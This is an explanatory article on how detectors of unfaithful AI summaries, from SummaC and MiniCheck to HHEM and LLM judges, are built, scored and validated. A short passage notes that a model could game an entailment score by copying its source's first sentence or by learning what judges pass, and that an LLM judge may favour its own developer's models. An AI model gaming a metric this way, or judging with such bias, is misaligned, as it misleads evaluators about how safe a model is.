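# How trustworthy are automatic detectors of unfaithful summaries as safety measurements?

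## What an unfaithful summary is and why models are used to find it

Large language models now summarise patient records, meetings, contracts and news. Sometimes a summary is unfaithful, meaning that it states something its source does not support, such as a reversed instruction or a detail that appears nowhere in the text. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations. To count them, developers and evaluators use a second model, called a detector, to check whether the source supports the summary. Some detectors are small classifiers trained only for this task. Others, known as LLM judges, are general language models prompted to make this judgement. The share of a model's summaries that a detector flags is the model's hallucination rate. These rates appear on public leaderboards and in arguments that a model is safe enough to use, so a detector's mistakes affect claims about the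 model.

### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful when its source supports every claim in it, and factual when its claims are true in the world. A summary can be one without being the other. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of summaries with expert labels, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. A summary that repeated the passage's claim would be faithful but false.

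Take an invented hospital note:

> The patient will have a hip operation on 14 May. She takes warfarin every evening. The surgeon told her to stop taking it five days before the operation and to start again the day after.

Here are three summaries of it.

| | Text | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | The patient should stop taking warfarin five days before her hip operation on 14 May. | Yes | Yes, if the note is right |
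| Summary B | The patient should stop taking warfarin five days after her hip operation on 14 May. | No, it contradicts the note | No, if the note is right |
| Summary C | The patient should stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, five days before her hip operation on 14 May. | No, the note has nothing on what warfarin is | Yes, if the note is right |

Under the strict definition, both summaries are unfaithful, although Summary B could lead to heavy bleeding in surgery and Summary C could only help a reader who did not know the drug.

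*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave these two kinds of error the names still in use. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, as Summary B does, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it, as Summary C does. The paper's annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems and found unsupported content in more than 70% of each system's output. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also false. Counting every addition as an error made little difference for those systems, because harmless additions like the one in Summary C were rare. They are no longer so rare. Bao and colleagues, working with models from 2024, needed a separate label, "benign", for additions that a reader would accept or welcome. A benign addition was the worst fault in 21% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet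 summaries they labelled, though they had deliberately picked summaries on which detectors disagreed.

Whether Summary C should count as an error is disputed. Maynez and colleagues would accept an addition that is true and improves the summary. One argument for a stricter standard is that someone who reads a summary to learn what the surgeon wrote will attribute everything in it to the surgeon. A stricter standard is also easier to apply, because a detector can test faithfulness using only the source, whereas testing truth requires evidence about the world.

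The choice of criterion affects the numbers a good deal. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as formulas. Let S ⊨ c mean that text S supports claim c. An answer breaks the faithfulness criterion if it contains any claim that S does not support (S ⊭ c). It breaks the factual-correctness criterion only if it contains a claim that S contradicts (S ⊨ ¬c) or a specific claim that is false. A claim can be unsupported without being contradicted, as in Summary C.

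They then gave LLM judges 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer, and compared the verdicts with human labels for factual correctness. On 300 answers by one small model, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt flagged 144 answers that the human annotator had accepted, and missed no incorrect ones. Changing the criterion in the prompt cut the false alarms to 40 but raised the misses to 17. With the same two prompts, Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only from 28 to 24, so the two leading models applied the same faithfulness instruction very differently. The gap is probably smaller for summaries, because a full document leaves far less room than a short reference answer for true statements that the source doesn't contain. But a published "hallucination rate" is still hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the judge applied.

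### Why people cannot check every summary

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians took ten minutes on average to score one AI summary of a patient's records. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, says its chart-summary feature was used over 16 million times a month in early 2026. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 2.7 million hours a month, or the full working time of some 17,000 clinicians. This estimate is rough because the clinicians scored nine qualities, not just faithfulness, and some of those uses may show the same summary twice. But even a tenth of that work would be more than the hospitals could do.

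Summaries of longer sources take more work to check. In *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, an annotator who had already read the book needed around ten hours to check five summaries of it, at a cost of $200 to $250. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) found that the slowest part of checking was locating the relevant evidence in the document. Unsupported claims are the hardest to check, because a checker can stop after finding support but has to search the whole source to be sure there is none.

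A random sample is enough to estimate how often one model writes unfaithful summaries, and checking 300 summaries at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. But every new model, version or prompt needs a fresh sample, and sampling doesn't catch errors in the patient summaries it leaves out. The best judge in the tests by Croxford and colleagues scored a summary in 22 seconds for about five cents. At that price, scoring Epic's 16 million summaries would cost about $800,000 a month, which is a large but possible expense.

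### Why word overlap does not find the errors

Automatic scoring of summaries is older than language models of this kind. For two decades the standard tool was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. The result is usually reported as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of the summary's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the summary).

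If Summary A is the reference, the dangerous Summary B gets a higher ROUGE-1 score than the harmless Summary C. B has 14 of A's 15 words and scores 0.93, while C has all 15 plus three more and scores 0.91. The faithful paraphrase "From 9 May she must pause her warfarin ahead of surgery" shares three words with A and scores 0.23.

Reference summaries can also be unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the BBC's own one-sentence introductions, which were used as references, and 77% contained something that the rest of the article did not support. Journalists add background, and a system that learned to match their introductions would learn to do the same with less knowledge to draw on.

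Human labels support this. In that study, ROUGE scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, while a model trained to recognise entailment (whether one text, if true, makes another true) reached 0.43. Later work on question answering found a similar gap. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three annotators judged 200 answers, and ROUGE's agreement with them was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for an LLM judge. The sample was chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary answers. Valjakka and colleagues did not select answers in that way, and they gave ROUGE-L the cutoff that best fitted the human labels, but it still missed 70 of the 134 bad answers from one model. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) describes ROUGE as "saturated" for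 present-day summaries, which are all so fluent that the score no longer separates them.

Hence the turn to detectors, which compare the summary with the source itself and try to judge meaning.

### How to measure a detector

A detector needs to be checked against human judgments. Suppose annotators have read 100 summaries and found 15 unfaithful. The table shows the results of two detectors on these summaries. One labels every summary faithful, while the other can tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones but makes some errors.

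| | Passes everything | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries flagged (of 15) | 0 | 12 |
| Faithful summaries passed (of 85) | 85 | 68 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 46% | 71% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and the useless detector scores best on it because it is right about the 85 faithful summaries and wrong about only the other 15. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of faithful ones that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Whatever the mix of summaries, a detector that passes everything or flags everything gets 50%, and one that decides by coin toss gets 50% on average.

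Macro-F1 takes more working out. For the unfaithful class, the imperfect detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 12 of 29, or 41%. Its recall is its sensitivity, 80%. The harmonic mean of those is 55%. The same sum for the faithful class gives 87%, and the average of the two is 71%. What pulls it down is the 17 false alarms, which outnumber the correct flags. (The detector that passes everything scores zero on the unfaithful class by convention.)

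The two measures also respond differently to the share of unfaithful summaries in the test set. If half of the 100 summaries were unfaithful and the imperfect detector kept its sensitivity and specificity, its balanced accuracy would stay at 80% while its macro-F1 rose from 71% to 80%. The six test sets pooled in *SummaC* (2021) did differ that much, with the share of faithful summaries ranging from 6% to 91%, so the paper adopted balanced accuracy. Its formula treats "faithful" as the positive class, which makes sensitivity the share of faithful summaries that the detector passes. Figures from such papers need converting before they are compared with others.

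Which detector ranks higher can also depend on the measure. On the difficult summaries in FaithBench, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge had the highest balanced accuracy, 58%, but a macro-F1 of 44%. One version of MiniCheck, a small trained classifier, scored 55% on both.

### What a safety measurement demands

Evaluators already rely a good deal on these scores. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatically graded tests, often graded by an LLM, as increasingly central to how organisations compare models. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) ranks models on a public leaderboard by the verdicts of three LLM judges. In medicine, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes a jury of LLMs for the "continuous safety monitoring" of clinical summaries. But consistent practices for making such evaluations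 valid and reproducible are only starting to appear, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency.

A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in how they define, sample and score what they test, which undermine their construct validity. Repeating a test does not establish its validity, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). A detector of unfaithful summaries must meet four requirements to be valid, and a high balanced accuracy does not guarantee any of them.

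A detector must catch the errors that matter. The imperfect detector flagged 12 of 15 unfaithful summaries. If 12 of those 15 were like Summary C and three were like Summary B, it might have caught every harmless addition and missed every dangerous reversal, and its sensitivity would still be 80%. The ranking of the models under test can also change with the severity of the errors counted. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest rate of ten models, 49%, if one counts only clear and unwanted errors. If one also counts doubtful and benign cases, its rate is 84% and it ties for seventh.

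The score must mean the same thing for every model in the comparison. Two models might each write 15 unfaithful summaries in 100, while a detector catches 12 of the first model's and six of the second's. With 17 false alarms for each, the published rates would be 29% and 23%, and the second model would look safer only because its errors are harder to detect. An LLM judge may also be too lenient towards models from its own developer. Google DeepMind used three judges, each from a different company, to reduce that risk.

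Rewording a summary without changing its claims should not change a detector's score. Otherwise, a difference in scores between two models may reflect only their style. Ramprasad and Wallace compared how much scores changed after harmless paraphrasing and after correcting real errors. For some detectors, paraphrasing changed the score more.

Last, the score must still measure faithfulness once developers start training and selecting models to do well on it. Maynez and colleagues pointed out early on that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system that copied that sentence would get a perfect entailment score. FACTS Grounding guards against the crudest version of this by disqualifying responses that do not properly answer the request. It also keeps 859 of its 1,719 test cases private, which prevents developers from training on those cases, but a model can still learn from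 other documents what sort of text the judges tend to pass.

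## How a detector turns a source and a summary into a score

A detector has to divide the source and the summary into pieces it can compare, find the part of the source that bears on each piece of the summary, decide whether that part supports the piece, and combine the decisions into a single score or verdict. Some designs do each step in separate code and others leave every step to one large model, but a mistake at any step changes the score. Besides trained classifiers and LLM judges, Ramprasad and Wallace list two older kinds of detector, one that uses an entailment model and one that generates and answers questions.

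### Entailment between pairs of sentences

Researchers had trained entailment models on large collections of sentence pairs, to sort each pair into entailment, contradiction or neutral, before anyone used them to check summaries. The models worked badly when applied to summaries in the obvious way, with the whole document as the first text and the whole summary as the second. In an example from *SummaC*, a model used this way gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

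SummaC's solution in 2021 was to go back to pairs of sentences. It split the document into M sentences and the summary into N, ran the entailment model on every pair, and arranged the entailment probabilities in a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. The simpler of its two versions then kept the highest value in each column, which is the best support that any single source sentence gives, and averaged those values. For the example above, the column maxima were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the average was 0.67. The matrix had located the bad sentence, but the final score would pass the summary at a cutoff of 0.5. (SummaC's developers chose a separate cutoff for each test set from labelled examples, which most users don't have.)

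Keeping only the maximum causes a different problem, which the hospital note from the previous section shows. Each of its summaries is one sentence, so each takes up one column. The scores here are invented, but they reflect what each sentence of the note can support on its own.

| Sentence of the note | Summary A (faithful) | Summary B ("after" for "before") | Summary C (adds "a blood thinner") |
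|---|---|---|---|
| The patient will have a hip operation on 14 May. | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| She takes warfarin every evening. | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The surgeon told her to stop taking it five days before the operation and to start again the day after. | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Column maximum, and final score | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Summary A is faithful, yet no single sentence of the note entails it. One sentence gives the date and type of operation, another names the drug, and a third gives the instruction but refers to the drug only as "it". Supporting A takes all three sentences, but the maximum uses the score from only one. A cutoff of 0.3 would still separate A from the other summaries, but finding that cutoff would require labelled summaries of similar notes. *SummaC* also reports tests with blocks of two source sentences. A would still fail with these blocks because they do not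 overlap: the operation and the drug would be in one block and the instruction in the next.

Taking the maximum also gives a false claim many chances to pass. Suppose an entailment model wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in a thousand, and these errors are independent. If a false claim is compared with 500 unrelated source sentences, the model will wrongly accept at least one pair 39% of the time. SummaC's other version reduced this risk. For each summary sentence, it counted how many source sentences fell into each of 50 score bands, and a small trained layer converted the counts into one number, so a single high score carried less weight. It still averaged these numbers across the summary sentences to get the final score.

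### Asking both texts the same questions

If a summary agrees with its source, the two should give the same answers to the same questions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, built a detector on that idea. Their program picks out the nouns and named entities in a summary as answers, and a language model writes a question for each one. Another model answers the questions using only the source, with "unanswerable" as a permitted output. The program then measures the word overlap between the two answers:

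precision = average, over the summary's questions, of F1(answer from the source, answer in the summary)

It also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary can answer them. With W(q) for the estimated importance of question q,

recall = Σ W(q) × P(the summary can answer q) ÷ Σ W(q)

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose Summaries A and B each yield five questions, with the answers "patient", "warfarin", "five days", "hip operation" and "14 May", and the note yields eight equally important questions.

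| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary's questions with matching answers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Note's questions that the summary can answer | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Final score | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The dangerous Summary B scores as well as the faithful one. Its error is in the word "after", which is neither a noun nor a named entity, so the program never generates a question directly about it. The closest question would be something like "How long after the operation should the patient stop taking warfarin?" A weak answering model may well return "five days", because that phrase is right beside "the operation" in the note. A stronger model would return "unanswerable", and B's precision would drop to 0.80. Summary C loses points because the note doesn't contain an answer to the question "What is warfarin?"

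Even A scores only 0.77, because it leaves out details such as when to restart the drug. The recall half of the score rewards completeness, which is useful for judging a summary overall but distorts a measurement of faithfulness. Recall also gives credit for wrong answers. In an example from Scialom and colleagues, a guard slips outside Buckingham Palace, and an unfaithful summary says it happened at St James's Palace. The summary still answers the question of where he slipped, so its recall does not drop, and only precision can reflect the error.

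F1 scores answers by word overlap, so it treats "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" as different answers. QuestEval lets a human checker see which questions failed, which a single entailment score cannot do, but it was slow. On the same graphics processor (GPU), *SummaC* measured 23 news articles a minute for QuestEval and about 430 for its own method. *QFS-Composer* (2026), on summarisation for languages with few resources, still uses QuestEval.

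### Classifiers trained for the task

The next detectors, such as AlignScore (2023), kept much of SummaC's arithmetic but replaced the entailment model with a classifier trained on longer passages. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the summary into sentences. The classifier estimates the probability that each chunk supports each sentence. AlignScore takes the highest probability for each sentence and averages these to get the summary's score.

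The whole hospital note fits into one chunk, so the classifier can combine all three sentences, and Summary A has a fair chance of passing. In a forty-page patient record, the date and the instruction may be in different chunks, and then AlignScore has the same difficulty as SummaC.

AlignScore's developers trained it on 4.7 million examples, which they converted automatically from datasets for seven other tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection. Some of the conversions introduced wrong labels. Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so the developers had a language model write incorrect ones, but some of these were right. After cleaning the data, Wang and colleagues trained a better detector on about a tenth as many examples. They also found that tiny changes in names and numbers, which in a medical summary would be drugs and doses, could make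 AlignScore give the wrong score. It gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze", while changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in another claim cut the score from 0.98 to 0.02.

*MiniCheck* (2024) is about a shortage of suitable training data. Existing entailment datasets had few claims that combine several facts from several sentences, and human labels for real model errors were expensive. Its developers therefore generated their own examples, in four main steps:

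1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that a patient must stop warfarin on 9 May, the pair could be "Her operation is on 14 May" and "She must stop warfarin five days before her operation".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of every pair. This document and the claim form a "supported" example.
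4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further GPT-4 check finds that the remaining material no longer supports the fact, the new document and the claim form an "unsupported" example.

The documents in steps 3 and 4 are nearly the same, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by counting shared words and has to learn to check every fact. The developers also made examples from real documents. They had GPT-4 summarise a passage in one sentence, deleted sentences from the passage one at a time, and recorded which facts in the summary the passage no longer supported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. With 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset, these were enough to train a model of 770 million parameters.

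MiniCheck returns a score between 0 and 1 for each claim and counts anything above 0.5 as supported. With several source documents, it takes the highest score, on the assumption that one document is enough to support any true claim. GPT-4's mistakes can end up in the training labels, and the synthetic training documents average fewer than 200 words, much shorter than most texts people want summarised. The training also merges contradiction and missing support into a single "unsupported" class, because contradictions were rare in the developers' test data. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would therefore give Summaries B and C the same label.

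HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, scores the whole summary at once instead of splitting it. It takes the source followed by the entire summary as one input and returns a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, developed HHEM and uses it to run a public leaderboard. On the leaderboard, Vectara counts every summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists HHEM with the same cutoff.

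A cutoff reduces each score to a pass or a fail, so 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Vectara's description of the first version of its detector includes the source "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and the summary "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub". The summary passed with a score of 0.61, though the source doesn't say whether the man drank anything or whether the drink was alcoholic.

Scoring the summary as a whole avoids an explicit average, but one unfaithful sentence can still have little effect on the score. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source is a short description of the film *Boyhood* that names no director or writer. The summary names both in its first sentence, then describes the plot faithfully. The first version of HHEM gave the summary 0.98 and version 2.1 gave it 0.26, but neither score shows which sentence is unfaithful.

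The first HHEM could take only 512 tokens, counting both source and summary. Later versions have no fixed limit, but Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* notes that HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download for free, was built from a model pre-trained mainly on short texts. As sources got longer, it missed more errors in one of two sets of dialogue transcripts and fewer in the other. The leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version built on a newer model, so tests of HHEM-2.1-Open do not establish how well the leaderboard's detector works. Outsiders can pay to run HHEM-2.3.

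### Judges that need only a prompt

To set up an LLM judge, a developer writes instructions, adds the source and the summary, and extracts a verdict from the model's output. The wording and structure of the instructions are therefore part of the detector. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven prompt templates with each of three judges before choosing which to use for its scores. Most of the templates follow one of three patterns.

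The whole-response prompt contains the user's request, the source and the response, and instructs the judge model to reason step by step before answering "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". This takes one model call, but the prompt doesn't require the judge to check every sentence.

With a span-level prompt, the judge gives a verdict on one marked span of the response and points to the evidence. It receives the whole response so it can resolve pronouns, but each span needs a separate call. An "implicit" variant uses only one call, in which the judge lists and labels every sentence, then rejects the response if any sentence is inaccurate.

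The JSON prompt, named after the data format, also has the judge check the whole response in one call. For every sentence, the judge must output the sentence, a label, a short reason and, where relevant, an excerpt from the source. The label is "supported", "unsupported", "contradictory" or a code for material that needs no source, such as greetings. In the stricter of two versions, a "supported" label requires an excerpt that fully entails the sentence, and the judge may use outside knowledge only if it is truly trivial. Under the strict version, a careful judge would output the following for the three summaries.

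| | Label | Excerpt from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | Supported | All three sentences, joined together |
| Summary B | Contradictory | "stop taking it five days before the operation" |
| Summary C | Unsupported | None |

This format handles Summary A better than SummaC's matrix does, because the instructions allow the judge to combine several excerpts. It also gives the reversed instruction in B a different label from the harmless addition in C, although C's label depends on whether the judge treats the meaning of "warfarin" as trivial knowledge. But FACTS Grounding fails a response for even one claim that the source does not support, whatever the label, so B and C count equally against the model that wrote them.

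Jacovi and colleagues also tried following each JSON label with a second call that checks whether the excerpt supports the sentence, given only those two texts. This should catch invented or irrelevant evidence. It would also reject Summary A if the judge had quoted only the surgeon's instruction, because that instruction refers to warfarin only as "it".

The judges' error rates depended heavily on the prompt. With the whole-response prompt, GPT-4o passed as faithful 94% of the responses that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. With the strict JSON prompt, it passed only 32% of them, but the share of faithful responses it wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 17%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the strict JSON prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the implicit span prompt. The original leaderboard therefore ran each judge with its best prompt and averaged the three judges'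 pass rates to get the published score.

A prompted judge can also change without anyone editing the prompt. Vectara ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on a public test set and found their precision and recall almost swapped compared with an earlier paper's figures. It suspected that OpenAI had updated the models in between. Vectara did not prove this, and it sells a competing detector, but any judge that a provider can update under the same name carries this risk. Ramprasad and Wallace found that judges may also rely on knowledge from training instead of the source. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) try to steer the judge by adding human-labelled summaries of the same article to the prompt, a method called FaithJudge.

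### Splitting a summary into claims

A sentence can make several claims, and a detector that gives it one verdict may miss a false one. *MiniCheck* gives an example from a broadcast interview. The summary sentence states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". It makes four claims, because it gives the views of both airlines and experts on both weather and labour problems. The expert in the transcript had said "Weather, I understand", so the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported. The other three claims are supported.

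Claim-wise checking makes such facts explicit by having a language model rewrite each sentence as a list of short claims, which the detector checks separately. Under the strict rule used in *MiniCheck*, a sentence passes only if all its claims pass. A person inspecting the verdict can see which claim failed.

But the result now depends on the split. A good split of Summary B would produce these claims:

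- The patient will have a hip operation on 14 May.
- The patient should stop taking warfarin five days after the operation.

The second is false according to the note, and a competent detector would flag it. A bad split might produce "The patient will have a hip operation on 14 May", "The patient should stop taking warfarin" and "There is an interval of five days". The note supports all three, because the split has removed the incorrect relation. A split could also remove relations expressed by "because", "unless" or "only if". Splitting can also damage a faithful summary. "The patient should stop taking warfarin" sounds permanent on its own, and a strict judge could reject it because the surgeon told her to start again after the operation.

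Pronouns and references to earlier sentences are another problem. The usual remedy is decontextualisation, in which a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "warfarin". *MiniCheck* tested this with GPT-4, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but the changes did not improve the accuracy of any detector tested. The paper speculates that detectors can often guess the missing context when the source covers the same subject. Rewriting can also introduce errors that were not in the summary.

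Splitting a summary into separate claims helps some detectors but not others. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, sentences typically contained two to four facts, so splitting them required about two to four times as many checks, and it barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. Tamber and colleagues compared checking each claim separately with scoring the whole summary at once for seven trained classifiers. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of four and lowered that of three. It helped one version of AlignScore a good deal but hurt the largest MiniCheck model, which was already good at checking several facts together.

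### Sources too long to check at once

Many detectors cannot take a long court judgment or a set of research papers as one input. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a workaround from earlier research, which is to search the source for likely evidence first. A small model converts every sentence of the source and the summary into a vector, so that sentences with similar content get similar vectors. For each summary sentence sⱼ, the program finds the K source sentences with the most similar vectors and adds w neighbouring sentences on either side of each. This gives K snippets, dⱼ₁ to dⱼK. If M is the detector and the summary has m sentences, then

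score(sⱼ) = max [ M(sⱼ, dⱼ₁), M(sⱼ, dⱼ₂), …, M(sⱼ, dⱼK) ]

score(summary) = [ score(s₁) + score(s₂) + … + score(sₘ) ] ÷ m

The detector never receives the rest of the source, so its verdict depends on the search finding the right passages. If the relevant passage in a patient's record refers to the drug only as "her anticoagulant", it may rank below a dozen routine entries that contain "warfarin" and be left out. The detector would then reject a faithful sentence for lack of evidence.

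Even a perfect search doesn't fix the problem with taking the maximum. Suppose the operation date is on page 2 of a record, the drug on page 9 and the surgeon's instruction on page 30. The search may find all three passages, but the formula scores Summary A against each one separately, so all three scores are low and so is the maximum. A larger w helps only when the passages are close together. Some claims, such as "the patient had no complications during her stay", depend on the entire document, and no snippet can establish them unless it states them directly.

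Joining the snippets into one input would let the detector combine their information, provided it can handle the length. Mujahid and colleagues found that wider windows helped most of the detectors they tested, though not equally in every field. Scores were least reliable for summary sentences that overlapped in meaning with large parts of the source. This is worrying because a major purpose of summarizing a long document is to condense many passages into one sentence.

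The average has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a serious error. If 19 of a summary's 20 sentences score 0.95 and one, a reversed drug instruction, scores 0.05, the average is 0.91. A faithful summary whose sentences all score 0.88, perhaps because its wording differs more from the source, would rank below this one. A single bad sentence lowers the average less in a longer summary.

Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would put these two summaries in the right order, but it would also let a single false alarm fail a whole summary. If a detector wrongly rejects 3% of faithful sentences, and these errors are independent, then failing every summary with a rejected sentence would fail 46% of faithful 20-sentence summaries. Mujahid and colleagues cite research in which weighting sentences by their role in the text worked better than a plain average. But no way of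 combining the scores can show how much harm an error might do, because each score measures only support. Estimating harm would require a separate measure of severity, which none of these detectors provides.

### What is in use in 2026 and what it costs

Vectara's leaderboard uses the company's commercial classifier, while FACTS Grounding uses prompted judges. Vectara's was last updated in May 2026, according to DEV.co. FACTS Grounding is now one of four benchmarks in a suite run by Kaggle, Google's data science platform, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Researchers use SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck mainly as points of comparison. Mujahid and colleagues tested all three, including a MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters that accepts up to 32,000 tokens.

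*MiniCheck* provides the most direct cost comparison, with many detectors run on the same 13,000 claims. The prices are from 2024 and have changed since, so the ratios between them matter more than the amounts.

| Detector | Cost or speed | Main use now |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | $0.85 for 13,000 claims | Research comparisons |
| QuestEval | 23 articles a minute on one GPU | Occasional research use |
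| AlignScore | $0.20 for 13,000 claims | Research comparisons |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.24 for 13,000 claims | Research comparisons |
| HHEM-2.1 | 0.6 seconds for a 4,096-token source on a consumer GPU | Earlier version of the leaderboard's detector |
| GPT-4 as judge, whole claims | $107 for 13,000 claims | Newer models do this job on leaderboards |
| GPT-4 as judge, claims split into facts | $212 for 13,000 claims | Same, where users need to locate errors |

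GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much as MiniCheck, though still less than a cent per claim. Time can matter more than money. Vectara reports that RAGAS, which checks each claim separately, took up to 35 seconds with GPT-4 on a source that HHEM-2.1 processed in 0.6 seconds. At those speeds, checking one summary for each of the 7,700 articles on Vectara's current leaderboard, one at a time, would take about 77 minutes with HHEM-2.1 and up to 75 hours with RAGAS.

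Prompted judges are slower but still practical for a leaderboard. Testing one model on FACTS Grounding takes about 10,300 verdicts, because each of the three judges evaluates all 1,719 responses twice, once for faithfulness and once for whether the response answers the request. Speed and price matter more to a hospital or company that wants to check every summary before anyone reads it. A small classifier can run on the organisation's own hardware and return a score almost at once, while a prompted judge adds a delay and a fee to each summary.

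## What the human labels mean and how far annotators agree

If the human labels used to test a detector are wrong, its measured accuracy will be too high or too low. FaithBench is a useful case because most of its annotators were experts on hallucination and they had separate labels for cases they found doubtful.

### How the FaithBench annotators worked

Bao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, started from the passages and summaries on the company's leaderboard. For each passage, they took one summary from each of ten models and ran five detectors on them. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, because they did not want to use experts' time on errors that any detector can find. A trial run showed that the annotators didn't know enough about European sports to judge many of the sports reports, and that some passages contradicted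 themselves. After the team removed those passages, and others with stray captions or advertisements, the first release had 66 passages and 660 summaries.

Eleven people labelled the summaries, and about half of them had published research on hallucination. Two or three annotators read each summary. They marked every span (stretch of text) that the passage did not seem to support, gave it a label and wrote down their reason. The whole summary then received the worst label given to any of its spans.

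| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Nothing unsupported | | |
| Benign | Unsupported, but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Questionable | People may differ over whether it is an error | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost three hours late |
| Unwanted | Contradicted by the passage, or neither supported nor true | Penguins cannot fly | No birds can fly |

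By these definitions, Summary B of the hospital note is unwanted because it reverses an instruction, and Summary C, which adds that warfarin is a blood thinner, is benign. But the two labels are hard to apply consistently. One passage from February 2020 reported 77,984 confirmed cases across China and beyond, and a summary called them cases of "the disease". The annotators marked this as unwanted because the passage never mentions a disease. Another summary called *Finding Dory* a film, which its passage doesn't state either, but they marked that as benign. Both additions are true and obvious, so both should have been marked benign under the definitions.

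### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who both label nearly everything "faithful" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the text. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. If Dₒ is the share of label pairs that disagree, and Dₑ is the share that would disagree if someone shuffled all the labels at random, then

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 summaries. If half of their labels are "unfaithful", shuffled labels would differ 50.3% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 10 ÷ 50.3, or 0.80. If only 15% of their labels are "unfaithful", shuffled labels would differ 25.6% of the time, and alpha is 0.61. A common rule of thumb, from Krippendorff, is to rely on labels with an alpha above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80.

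For FaithBench's two clear classes, consistent and unwanted, alpha was 0.748. When Bao and colleagues merged benign with consistent and compared that group with unwanted, it was 0.679. Adding questionable as a third class brought it down to 0.58. (The version that Bao and colleagues published in 2025, with 750 summaries, has almost the same values but describes the 0.679 as a three-way split of consistent, benign and unwanted, so it is not certain which comparison that figure belongs to.)

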